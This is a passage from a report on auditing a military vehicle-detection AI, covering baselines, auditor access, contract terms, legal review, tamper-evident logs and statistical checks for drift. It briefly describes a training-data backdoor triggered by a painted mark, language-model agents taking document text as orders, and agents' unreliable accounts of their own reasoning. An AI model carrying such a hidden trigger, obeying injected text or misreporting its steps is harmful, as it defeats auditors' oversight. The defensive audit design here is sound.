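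The ministry also needs criteria for more than the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates audits of the model, of the technical and organisational systems around it, and of the governance that authorises its use. The paper is about companies that build the most capable AI models, but the division also applies to a ministry. Evidence about the model is the most direct but goes out of date fastest, while findings about who may authorise what stay valid longest. A ministry could therefore recheck the tool's error rate every few weeks and its approval procedures once a year.

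### Fixing the baseline

The baseline for the vehicle tool has to identify the exact version of the software by its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. It should also record the camera, the altitude, the confidence level at which the tool raises a flag, the season and terrain of the test pictures, and how the testers arrived at 5%. It has to define "open terrain", perhaps as a maximum share of tree cover. The ministry should withhold some of the test pictures from the contractor, who could otherwise train the next version on them and raise its score without improving the tool.

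The hardest entry in the baseline is the list of changes that send the tool back for approval. Under a US memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. They must also use documentation from other services that have already cleared a system for the same threat. (The final wording may differ, since Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of his counter-drone guidance in November, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.) Repeating identical tests is wasteful, so the rule is sensible if people know what counts as a material change. If the baseline doesn't say whether retraining on pictures of snow or fitting a new camera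 counts, the decision falls to whoever is in the greatest hurry.

When a supplier updates software continuously over a network, there may be no finished product to approve. Goussac and Boulanin, in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe this as a challenge to traditional procurement, which assumes a fixed product that meets requirements set beforehand. The ministry can freeze the version it tested and forgo improvements, or accept updates and test each one before it reaches the units. If it installed updates without testing them, an auditor would have nothing to compare the fielded tool against.

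### Choosing the auditor

No available auditor is independent, expert and cleared for secret material all at once. The ratings below are rough, and they vary between countries.

| Auditor | Independence | Expertise | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | Very low, since it checks its own work | Knows the model best | Yes |
| Vendor | Very low, since it wants the next contract | High on the product, lower on its use in the field | Usually, for its own product |
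| Military test organisation | Moderate | High on testing, uneven on AI | Yes |
| Inspector general | Fairly high, but inside the ministry | High on auditing, often has to borrow AI specialists | Yes |
| Legislative audit office | High, since it reports to parliament | As for the inspector general | For some staff |
| Outside research body or firm | High, unless the vendor pays it | Often the highest on AI | Rarely |

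Independence depends a good deal on who can stop an audit or cut the auditor's budget. The US defence secretary can legally prohibit an inspector general's audit to protect certain national security information, but the inspector general must then inform Congress. The Pentagon's office for operational testing reports to Congress as well as to the secretary, yet in May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half. Legislative auditors are better protected from ministerial interference, but they depend on the ministry's cooperation to see secret files and can usually recommend changes but not order them.

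The vendor and the developers can still help with the audit, because they can answer questions that would take an outsider months to work out. Goussac and Boulanin hold that states should keep their own capacity to test what suppliers claim. That capacity is expensive, and ministries are short of people with the skills, but without it the ministry has to rely on the contractor for the 5% figure.

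Gomez and colleagues compare three ways a company can staff its internal audits: with its own people, with an outside firm, or with an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. They find that the mixed arrangement makes it easier to give people different levels of access while preserving independence. A defence ministry could do the same by having its inspector general lead the audit and hire a few specialists whom the ministry clears for the work. The contractor should have no say in choosing them. This would satisfy the ministry more than it would the public, since the specialists could not publish much of what they saw. A legislative auditor could later repeat part of the work to address the public's concerns.

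### What the auditor may see

At the lowest level of access, the auditor can only query the system, submitting pictures and seeing which ones the tool flags. This is enough to estimate an error rate. If the auditor collects 1,000 flags and finds 50 wrong, the true rate for pictures like those is probably between about 3.7% and 6.5%.

The error estimate applies only to pictures like those the auditor submitted. Suppose an enemy tampered with the training data so that the tool ignores any vehicle with a certain painted mark, and that the mark appears in one picture in a million. An auditor who submits 10,000 ordinary pictures has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The auditor also can't tell from queries why the tool was right, so a tool that has learned to recognise churned earth instead of vehicles passes as long as the test pictures come from the plain. Nor can the auditor be sure that the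 version answering the queries is the one in the field. Query access therefore supports a claim such as "about 5% wrong on this sample", but not "no hidden faults" or "safe in other terrain".

An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its outputs, can use the fingerprint to check whether this is the approved version. The auditor can also search systematically for small changes to a picture that make the model miss a vehicle, which is far more efficient than guessing. But no known method finds every planted fault.

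Internal documents may be more useful to an auditor than the model's weights, and reading them takes no machine-learning skill. If the contractor tested the tool on orchards last spring, got 12%, and left the result out of its report to the ministry, the auditor could learn from one email what months of queries might not reveal. Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might need into structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, control designs), operational (interviews, incident records) and technical (logs, code, model evaluations). An auditor of the vehicle tool would want some of each, because technical information reveals little about whether analysts are looking at the pictures, and an organisation chart doesn't show how the tool performs on orchards.

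*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits of AI companies by how much assurance they give. The lowest of its four levels is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A ministry could adopt the practice of stating the level next to the conclusion, because "no serious faults found" gives more assurance after three months with access to the weights and files than after a week of queries.

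Giving auditors more access also increases the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues treat this as the main drawback of technical access and list ways to contain it, such as tiers of access, a "clean room" in which auditors inspect material under controlled conditions, and limits on how long and how fast auditors can work with a system. The danger is greater for a military tool, because an enemy with the weights could keep testing camouflage until it found a kind that defeats the tool. That is a good reason to keep the weights inside a ministry building, but it hardly justifies keeping cleared auditors out.

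### Writing the rights into the contract

Access that the contract does not grant may turn out to be a favour from the supplier. Goussac and Boulanin identify two moments that matter most: when the military specifies its requirements, which should be explicit, testable and fit to go into a contract, and when it signs, because the contract fixes what the supplier must deliver and prove. For the vehicle tool, the ministry would want at least:

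- a copy of each fielded version, which the ministry may keep and test on its own pictures without asking the supplier;
- records of the training data, and all test results, including the bad ones;
- ownership of the logs, in a format that others can read;
- notice of every proposed change, and the right to refuse it;
- access for auditors whom the ministry names, including legislative ones, and the right to show them the results;
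- the same duties for subcontractors, and for some years after the contract ends or the supplier goes bankrupt.

Some of these terms already have official precedents. A Pentagon instruction in effect since 8 September 2026 covers AI that helps people write software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, approved AI services must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use, and software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. The instruction does not cover a fielded tool that looks for tanks, but its wording would need little change to do so.

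Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable a system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The limit on disabling systems protects units in combat, and the limit on modifying them incidentally protects the audit baseline. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

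The "any lawful use" rule, over which the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, also affects auditors. If suppliers may no longer restrict how the military uses their models, auditors can no longer rely on the contract to limit use. The law of armed conflict would not by itself forbid using the tool in orchards, so the tool would be limited to open terrain only if the ministry wrote that limit into its own approval.

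Critics usually complain that such terms slow down procurement and deter start-ups. Goussac and Boulanin reply that suppliers lose more time when they have to guess what a ministry wants, and recommend that states publish their expectations, down to acceptable error rates and testing protocols. Their reply is plausible but unproven, because they draw on policy documents, interviews and a workshop and do not measure any delays. Adding audit rights later is surely worse, though, because by then the supplier can charge what it likes.

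### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is one of the few rules in this area with the force of treaty law. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol binds more than 170 states. The United States never ratified it but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and even an urgent waiver under Directive 3000.09 does not remove the requirement for a legal review.

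The reviewing lawyers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For AI, answering the last question requires test results, because lawyers cannot judge whether a system distinguishes tanks from tractors without knowing how often and where it confuses them. The US counter-drone memo calls for lawyers to review such weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. Ten days may be enough if that information includes error rates for each kind of terrain, but a longer review would not help much if the lawyers receive only the manufacturer's marketing material.

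Lawyers may disagree about whether the vehicle tool needs a review. Because it fires no weapon, some would call it an aid to intelligence, while others would treat software that shapes targeting as part of a means or method of warfare. A cautious ministry would review it anyway, and would do so again after any change that might alter the answer, such as retraining the tool or connecting it to a munition.

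An Article 36 review differs from an audit because the state examines its own weapon, usually before anyone has used it, and need not publish the result. The lawyers' conclusion often rests on assumptions about how the weapon will be used, and the audit criteria should include those assumptions. For example, if the lawyers found a tool lawful because an analyst would check everything it flagged, their opinion no longer covers a unit whose analysts have stopped checking.

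## The records an audit needs

A record of which pictures the analysts in the valley opened would exist only if somebody had arranged for it, probably years earlier, when nobody expected the unit to leave the plain. In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) recommend choosing records by starting from the questions an auditor will ask. They advise against collecting everything, because a mass of records can hide what matters and creates privacy and storage problems. In one of their projects, a federal agency used machine learning to extract details from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to know which kinds of detail the software kept getting wrong. The project therefore logged version numbers, times, whether each run finished, the software's confidence and every correction a user made.

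### Five sources of evidence

Development records cover where the training pictures came from, which tests the engineers ran and which weaknesses they knew about. Without them, nobody can tell whether the vehicle tool was trained on pictures of orchards before it was used in the valley. If it was trained on thousands of them and still fails there, adding more may not fix it. The Australian company Athena AI makes a tool that warns operators about people and objects they may not target, such as the wounded or buildings with protected symbols. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company can trace every neural network in the tool to its training data, its training settings, its results on unseen footage and the requirements it had to pass. Bornstein works for Athena AI, so this is a supplier's account of its own product, but a ministry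 could require the same records in a contract.

An auditor also needs configuration records to check whether the tool that flagged the farmer's tractor was the one the ministry approved. The model's fingerprint is not enough to establish this. If a unit lowers the confidence level for raising a flag from 0.60 to 0.50 to catch more vehicles, the tool will flag more tractors, but the model file and its fingerprint will stay the same. The record has to include such settings and when each workstation received each update, since two versions may run side by side for weeks.

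Operational records consist of the tool's inputs and outputs, the confidence score for each output, and the time. To tell whether the new camera or the software update raised the error rate in the valley, an auditor needs to know which camera and software version produced each flag. Confidence scores are harder to interpret. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 report from Australia's defence research agency, DSTG, came out of a workshop where participants asked what a confidence of 65% means and whether it helps anyone. For a single tool, an auditor can find out what the score means by taking all the flags with a confidence near 0.65 and counting how many turned out to be military vehicles. DSTG also points out that the usual confidence score does not show whether an object belongs to any category the model was trained to recognise. The tool might flag a combine harvester with high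 confidence because its training data included none, and an auditor would need the image itself to discover the error.

The records about people should show what the analyst saw and for how long, and what they decided and why. Without these records, nobody can tell whether the analyst had a fair chance of noticing the error. Memory is a poor substitute for them. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a fighter. As DSTG recounts, the computer readouts confirmed a civilian transponder signal, yet several of the crew recalled the aircraft being identified as an F-14, and crew members had reported that it was descending when it was climbing.

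Finally, only outcome records can show whether there was a tank in the field. They come from patrols, later imagery or the farmer's complaint, and are usually the least complete of the five kinds of record, as well as unrepresentative. DSTG observes that decisions that turn out well may never come under scrutiny, so a ministry that waits for complaints will learn mostly about strikes. It should also check a random sample of flags, including rejected ones, because some of those will have marked real tanks.

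These records belong to different organisations and come in different formats. To join them, an auditor needs a shared identifier and clocks that agree. If a patrol report mentions only "the farm by the bridge" and three flags that morning were near a bridge, the auditor may not be able to tell which flag the report refers to.

### One entry in full

Here is a complete log entry for one flag, with invented values.

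| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 |
| Picture taken | 12 May 2026, 09:14:07.2 UTC |
| Flag shown | 09:14:09.0 |
| Analyst decided | 09:14:13.4 |
| Source | Drone 7, day camera, altitude 1,800 m |
| Place | Map square 4471, tree cover 35% (approved limit 10%) |
| Picture file | Fingerprint 9c41…, stored separately |
| Software | Version 2.3, fingerprint e07b… |
| Threshold | 0.60 |
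| Output | "Possible military vehicle", with the corners of the box |
| Confidence | 0.71 |
| On the analyst's screen | Box and label; confidence hidden; full-resolution picture not opened |
| Flags waiting | 6 |
| Analyst | A-17 (a code; another office holds the name) |
| Decision | Accepted |
| Reason chosen | "Tracks visible" |
| Passed to | Intelligence desk, 09:14:14.0 |
| Outcome | None yet; a later entry will refer to this one |
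| Previous entry's hash | 5f2a… |
| This entry's hash | b81d… |

The tool was running among trees, which its approval did not cover. Analyst A-17 accepted the flag without opening the full-resolution picture, which broke the rules if analysts are required to open it first. However, six more flags were waiting and the screen showed no confidence figure. The flag was visible for 4.4 seconds, but A-17 may have looked at it for less time, because the software cannot detect whether an analyst is studying the picture.

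The outcome has to go into a separate entry because nobody may change an old one. For example, entry 50,031, written nine days later, might read "refers to 48,213; patrol found a tractor".

### Tamper-evident logging

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. The standard protection is a hash chain, in which the logging software computes each entry's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, from that entry and the previous hash. Each hash therefore depends on the whole log up to that point.

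Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64 characters, but a simpler rule can show how the chain works. Each entry is the flag number followed by 1 for "accepted" or 0 for "rejected". The rule multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

| Event | Entry | Calculation | Hash |
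|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 118 rejected | 1180 | 0 × 31 + 1180 = 1,180 | 183 |
| Flag 119 accepted | 1191 | 183 × 31 + 1191 = 6,864 | 882 |
| Flag 120 rejected | 1200 | 882 × 31 + 1200 = 28,542 | 626 |

Suppose flag 119 was the tractor, and someone changes its entry to 1190 so that the analyst appears to have rejected it. The entry's hash should now be 881, but the log still has 882, so an auditor who recalculates it will notice. If the forger changes that hash to 881, the third hash should be 595, but the log still has 626.

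The forger can correct that one too. The log then runs 183, 881, 595, and every sum works out. A computer can rewrite a million entries this way in seconds, so a chain that never leaves the unit stops only careless forgers. It becomes much stronger once an outsider, such as parliament's auditor, holds the number 626, because the rewritten log ends in 595. (With the toy rule, a patient forger could find other false entries that lead back to 626, since only 997 hashes are possible. Nobody knows a practical way of doing this with SHA-256.)

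The outsider learns practically nothing about the flags from the hash, so a ministry can share hashes of secret logs, in principle even with foreign inspectors. A forger can still rewrite entries logged since the last hash. If the unit sends a hash every midnight, that is up to a day's entries, or 200 flags. If it sends one every hour, that is up to about eight flags.

Hashes cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, however often the unit sends them. If a colleague clicked "accept" while A-17 was out of the room, the log records A-17's code and the chain preserves the error. The chain also cannot show that the log is complete. If the unit switches logging off for an afternoon, the next entry links to the last one before the gap, and the numbering continues without a break.

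A partial remedy is for the software to write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, so that gaps in the log are visible. A better one is to compare the log with a count that somebody else keeps. If the intelligence desk received 131 accepted flags and the log contains 128, three are missing from the log. Gomez and colleagues list checking whether logging captures the relevant interactions as one of the tasks of a system-level audit.

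### The ethical black box

The best-known proposal for machine records is modelled on aircraft flight recorders. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry a device that continuously records sensor data and the machine's internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to find out why a robot caused an accident. Winfield, Webb and colleagues later tried out the idea in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), in which volunteers investigated a staged accident.

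*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. By default, the recorder stores movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera picture about every ten seconds. It also stores commands whenever someone gives them. It can store each decision with a reason, such as a left turn because of an obstacle.

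The draft would need stricter requirements before a ministry could use it. The only robot data a record must contain is the time on the robot's own clock. Sensor readings, commands and decisions are optional. Each record ends in a checksum, but the checksum is non-cryptographic and does not link to the previous record. It would reveal accidental damage, but anyone who altered a record on purpose could compute a new one. In the draft's worked example, a command to halt and a later command to run carry the same time, 08:40:27.1, although the second sits between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. The order of the records suggests that the robot stood still for about twelve seconds, but the times alone suggest that it never stopped. The repeated time is surely a mistake, but it shows why each entry needs a sequence number as well as a time.

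The recorder also overwrites its oldest records when it is full. This works for a plane crash because the crash stops the recording and prompts an inquiry. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and some car recorders as little as 30 seconds. The vehicle tool keeps running after a mistake, and the patrol that finds the tractor may arrive nine days later, when a recorder of that kind would already have overwritten its data on the mistake.

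### IEEE 7001 and Australia's traceability facet

In 2021 the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets out what five groups should each be able to learn about a system: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft. The draft's levels of transparency for accident investigators, given in a shortened version for robots, are cumulative. The last column applies them to the vehicle tool.

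| Level | Requirement | For the vehicle tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording that can replay the situation around an accident | Drone video |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the machine's movements | Pictures, clicks and flags |
| 3 | The same in an existing standard format, plus high-level decisions | A log that any cleared auditor can read |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Difficult for a neural network |
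| 5 | Tools to help visualise the log | A replay of the analyst's screen |

Most of the difficulty is at Level 4. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes the recorders in driverless cars for showing what went wrong but not why. But Winfield and colleagues report a concern from the drafting group that a system that generates its own reasons adds an interpretation that may be mistaken. An auditor should therefore ask for the raw inputs and outputs first and treat any generated reason as a lead to follow up.

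A supplier's claim to be "compliant with IEEE 7001" means little by itself. Under the draft standard, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and for users level 1 requires only a manual. A contract should therefore name the group and the level. None of the investigator levels in the shortened version covers what the operator saw or for how long, so a ministry would have to add that requirement.

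Traceability is one of five facets of ethical AI in a report from DSTG, Australia's defence research agency, alongside responsibility, governance, trust and law. It covers people and institutions as well as the machine. Workshop participants wanted the armed forces to record the assumptions behind a system and the history of its training and testing, to let others scrutinise its operators' expertise, and to be able to "rewind" a decision that went badly. They added that a defensible decision under uncertainty can still end badly, so a record of a bad outcome doesn't prove a fault. Australian law already requires government departments to keep records of certain decisions, and the report expects that duty to extend to decisions by AI. It does not settle whether the developer, the user or the system itself must produce the evidence. The report reflects a single workshop, and DSTG states that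 it does not represent the government's views.

### What to keep, and for how long

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left it to future research to determine which data a black box should record, how often and over what period. For the vehicle tool, much of the answer follows from how much storage each kind of record needs. Ten hours of video at 5 megabits a second take 22.5 GB. Ten thousand event entries of 2 KB each, enough to cover 50 days of flags, take 20 MB, less than a thousandth as much. A year of entries needs about 146 MB, which fits on a cheap memory stick, while a year of video from one drone, at ten hours a day, needs about 8.2 TB.

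Even that is affordable in a data centre. The bottleneck is more likely to be the link from the field. At 2 megabits a second, the 10,000 entries take 80 seconds to send, but a day's video takes 25 hours, so the unit would fall further behind every day.

A compromise is to keep a 40-second clip around each flag. At 25 MB a clip, 200 flags a day take up 5 GB. To find what the tool missed, an auditor also needs footage in which it flagged nothing. Keeping twelve minutes of such footage, chosen at random each day, adds 0.45 GB and brings the total to about a quarter of the size of the full video.

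How long to keep these records depends on when somebody will ask for them. With a quarterly audit, the ministry must keep the full video for three months plus the time an auditor needs to request it, say 120 days, which means storing 2.7 TB per drone at any one time. Samuel (2026), in *Transforming in Contact*, suggests reviews at fixed intervals, such as 30, 90 and 180 days, and clips should be kept well beyond the longest of these. The entries are small enough to keep for the life of the tool and many years after. The ministry must keep every version of the model for just as long, so that an old picture can be run through the software that flagged it. Twenty versions of 500 MB each take only 10 GB.

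If an entry is involved in a strike, a complaint or a suspected fault, the ministry should keep everything connected with it until the matter is closed, even if the retention schedule would allow its deletion. The ministry also needs to record each deletion, the rule that allowed it and the person responsible, because otherwise an auditor cannot tell routine deletion from the destruction of evidence.

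Brundage and colleagues describe choosing an audit trail as a trade-off between efficiency, completeness, resistance to tampering and other properties. In 2020 they found no established standard for making that trade-off in AI.

### Records for language-model agents

An agent needs a longer record because it chooses its own steps. Suppose the ministry adds an agent that reads the day's accepted flags, looks up each place on a map server, asks a second agent about traffic on nearby roads and drafts a summary for the commander. The summary reports a column gathering near the bridge, and there is no column. To find out why, an auditor would need:

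- the instructions, meaning the agent's standing orders, the commander's request and every text the agent read on the way, because a language model may treat a sentence in a document as an order;
- each tool call, with the exact request, the reply and the permissions under which the agent made it, since the agent may have asked the map server for the wrong square;
- attempts that failed or that a safety check blocked;
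- every message between the agents, with sender, recipient, time and an identifier for the task, or the second agent's log will be a heap of answers without questions;
- whatever a person approved, in the exact wording that person saw.

Two 2026 papers on agents support keeping two of these records. The blocked email in *Auditable Agents* is a reason to log failures. *The Controllability Trap* calls for test instructions, and a log of the real instructions lets an auditor check whether they resembled the test ones.

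An audit needs a record of the original run because rerunning the agent may not reproduce it. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and the map server will have changed since. The agent's account of its own reasoning is also unreliable evidence of why it acted, as the Singapore Consensus warns, so an auditor should keep that account but compare it with the tool calls.

For the same reason, the agent should not write its own log. Every call and message should have to pass through separate software that records it and that the agent can't alter. This applies the one-way flow of the ethical black box to a program, and the log also needs a hash chain. The Pentagon's new rules for AI that helps write software fall well short of this, because they require records that identify the configuration but none of the steps the AI took.

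The size of these records can become a problem. An agent that takes 40 steps and sends the model 50 KB of text per step produces 2 MB per task, a thousand times as much as one flag. Most of that text is repeated each time, so storing only the new text reduces the size considerably.

### Intrusion and capture

Analysts may reasonably object to a log that records how long they look at each item, since a supervisor could use it to rank them or decide on promotions. Participants in DSTG's workshop had similar worries about using AI on personnel data, including that software might combine sources to identify who wrote an anonymous comment. The vehicle tool's log still has to include personal data, because who made each decision is part of the evidence, so it can't follow Winfield and colleagues' suggestion to leave such data out for a hospital cleaning robot.

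The usual safeguard, replacing names with codes and having another office hold the key and release it only for a formal inquiry, is weaker in a small unit, where anyone with the duty roster can guess who A-17 is. Rules on how the records are used matter more. The ministry can give supervisors only averages for the whole shift and forbid the use of individual timings in appraisals. It can also point out that the log protects analysts. Entry 48,213, for example, shows that six flags were waiting, a fact about staffing that A-17 would want an inquiry to know. Restraint also keeps the timings useful to auditors, because analysts who learn that four seconds attracts attention will leave each picture open for fifteen while they do something else.

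The military objection is that a captured log would help the enemy. It would show where the drones flew and which vehicles the tool scored just below the threshold, and the enemy could use those scores to improve its camouflage. The risk is real, and DSTG mentions Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone and insurgents who reportedly used $26 software to intercept a Predator's unencrypted video in 2009.

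Encryption solves much of this problem. The workstation can encrypt each entry so that only the ministry can decrypt it, which keeps the log unreadable to anyone who captures the machine. The drone can carry a few hours of data instead of months. However, the unit can't consult its own past entries, and if the ministry loses its key, nobody can read the log. Fighting will destroy some logs in any case. If the enemy did obtain a readable log and published an altered version, the ministry could use hashes held elsewhere to prove the alteration, provided it was willing to release the original.

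The objection about intrusion is harder to answer, because encryption doesn't restrain the people who hold the key. Whether analysts can trust those people depends on who investigates misuse of the log, and the ministry should decide who will investigate before it starts timing analysts.

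## Checking whether a fielded system still performs as approved

With these records, an auditor can test whether the vehicle tool in the valley still performs as it did in its approval tests. Before counting mistakes, the auditor checks which version each workstation runs, because if half of them run an old version, a single error rate would mix results from different versions. The calculations below assume that a patrol or later imagery can show what was on the ground for every flag the auditor picks, though war often prevents this.

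### The version and its settings

The auditor computes the fingerprint of the model file on every workstation and compares it with the baseline. The auditor should use a separate program for this rather than rely on the version number on the tool's start screen, because an installer that failed halfway may have changed the number but not the model. The auditor should also compare the confidence threshold and the other settings with the baseline.

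Even when the fingerprint matches, there may be problems elsewhere in the software. The auditor can run a fixed set of pictures through the workstation and compare the boxes and confidence scores with those on file from the approval tests. A different graphics chip may cause tiny differences. If a score drops from 0.71 to 0.58, something else has changed, perhaps the code that shrinks each picture before passing it to the model.

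### The conditions of use

Next, the auditor counts how many of the month's flags fall outside each limit in the baseline. Suppose half of the flags in the valley come from ground with more than 10% tree cover, the approved limit. That would be a finding even if the error rate were 3%, because nobody approved the tool for that ground.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the vehicle tool, but it contains a useful list for this comparison. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) quotes the directive as requiring a new senior review for a variant of an approved weapon if the variant's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Countermeasures are easy to forget because no log has a field for them, so the auditor has to ask the intelligence staff whether the enemy has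 started using nets or decoys.

### Drawing the sample

Patrols can't visit 200 places a day, so the auditor draws flags at random from the log, each with the same chance of selection. The unit should hand over the log's latest hash before the draw, so that nobody can alter the chosen entries unnoticed. The unit should also have no influence over which flags the patrols visit, because it might favour those near roads, which are the easiest to check. Tractors use roads too, so a sample of roadside flags could make the tool look worse than it is.

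If a drone circles a farm and the tool flags the same tractor thirty times, the auditor learns little more than from a single flag. The auditor should group such repeated flags and count each group once when working out how large a sample to take.

The auditor draws a second sample from stored footage that the tool did not flag, to look for vehicles it missed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar check for hospitals that let software clear X-rays without a radiologist, in which radiologists would re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal. According to the paper, incident reports would probably not be enough, because staff report few of the faults in medical devices.

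### Establishing ground truth

Before the patrols go out, the auditor has to decide what counts as an error, using the same rule as the approval tests. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, found that some detectors scored lower because the reference box around a military vehicle included its gun barrel and the detector's box did not. An analyst would have found the vehicle with either box. If the auditor scores more strictly than the original testers did, the measured error rate will rise even if the tool has not changed.

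The people who establish ground truth should not see the tool's confidence or the analyst's decision, and two of them should judge each case separately. Even a few mistakes by these checkers can distort the measured error rate. Suppose 5% of the tool's flags are wrong, and the checkers misjudge 3% of the wrong flags and 3% of the correct ones. In every hundred flags, they will on average recognise 4.85 of the 5 wrong ones and mistakenly count 2.85 of the 95 correct ones as wrong, so they will report an error rate of 7.7%.

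### Estimating the error rate

To tell an error rate of 12% from the approved 5%, the auditor needs about 82 flags:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.12 × 0.88)) ÷ (0.12 − 0.05)]² ≈ 82

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching the decline. The square roots measure how much the number of wrong flags varies by chance at each rate.

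If 5% of a tool's flags are wrong, a sample of 82 will contain about four wrong flags. At 12%, it will contain about ten. The auditor raises the alarm at eight. A tool working as approved, at 5%, will reach eight by chance about one time in twenty, while a faulty tool at 12% will stay below eight and pass slightly more than one time in five.

If the auditor finds ten wrong flags, or 12%, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 21%. The auditor can then conclude that the tool no longer meets its 5% limit, but can't tell how bad it has become.

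A tool can pass this check with six wrong flags out of 82, even though its true rate of wrong flags could be as high as 15%. To vouch for the tool, the auditor needs the ministry to set a maximum rate, say 8%, and needs enough evidence that the true rate is below it. If the true rate is still 5%, the auditor must check about 440 flags to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 8%. After checking only 82, the auditor should report that the sample gave no clear sign of decline, without claiming that the tool "still performs as approved".

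Repeating the test also creates false alarms. A weekly check of 82 flags will raise two or three false alarms a year even if the tool still performs as approved. A first alarm should therefore lead to a second sample rather than immediate withdrawal, with use temporarily restricted if the possible harm is serious.

The overall error rate can also fail to show where the errors occur. The tool might still be wrong 5% of the time on the valley's open ground but 19% of the time among trees. If half the flags come from each, the overall rate is 12%. If the tool were then withdrawn altogether, the unit would lose its warnings on the open ground, where the tool works.

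But a sample of 82 contains only about 41 flags from each kind of ground, with perhaps two wrong in the open and eight among trees. A gap this wide would turn up in about one sample in eleven even if trees made no difference. A firm answer needs a larger sample from each condition. Testing ten combinations of terrain, camera and season at 82 flags each would take 820 flags. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm across the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The auditor should name the conditions to test beforehand, because anyone who searches through enough of them afterwards will find one that looks bad.

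### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose the auditor also checks 300 random flags for a more serious mistake, flagging an ambulance, and finds none. If the tool made this mistake once in 100 flags, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. But at 200 flags a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly two flagged ambulances a day.

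If the mistake happens once in 10,000 flags, the tool makes it about every 50 days, and a sample of 300 flags has a 3% chance of including a case. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 flags, which is everything the tool produces in 150 days. Sampling is good at measuring common errors, but a small sample will probably miss a rare one, however harmful it is.

Rare failures may also be concentrated in conditions nobody sampled. Kwik imagines drones that mistake civilians for targets when a pattern in the local clothing appears from a particular angle. The testers had included regional dress but not that angle. The failure is very rare across all deployments but happens repeatedly in that region, where each platoon commander knows of only one case and assumes it was an accident. Kwik proposes pooling reports from different units so that someone can notice that the failures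 recur.

An auditor can also test for the failure directly by collecting 300 pictures of ambulances and counting how many the tool flags. This is far more efficient than waiting for ambulances to appear in a random sample, but it works only for failures that somebody has thought of.

### Deciding whether the approval still holds

The approval does not cover the tool's use in the valley, because the tool is running among trees, which the approval excluded. Ten of the 82 flags were wrong, and that error rate gives no reason to extend the approval. If the auditor had found only five wrong flags, all on approved ground, the approval would stand for now, with a note that 82 flags are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

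An approval can also lose its basis even when every entry in the baseline still matches. Kwik points out that most rules on new reviews require one when the system or its use changes. In his drone example, neither had changed, but people had just learned of a fault that had been there from the start. The auditor should therefore ask whether the official would have approved the tool, on the same conditions, knowing what the audit found. If not, someone has to decide again whether to approve it.

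For this reason, Kwik wants legal reviewers to treat every approval as provisional. He acknowledges that current law does not clearly require this and that it would burden states with few resources. But without it, an approval would rest on a belief that the ministry knows to be false.

### How drift arises

Drift can start in the system, as when an update changes the model or a unit lowers the detection threshold. It can also start in the inputs, as when snow falls, a new camera is fitted or drones fly higher. In a third kind, called concept drift, the same image comes to mean something different. If the enemy starts moving troops in civilian lorries, or farmers buy old army trucks, a label that used to be right becomes wrong even though the image is the same.

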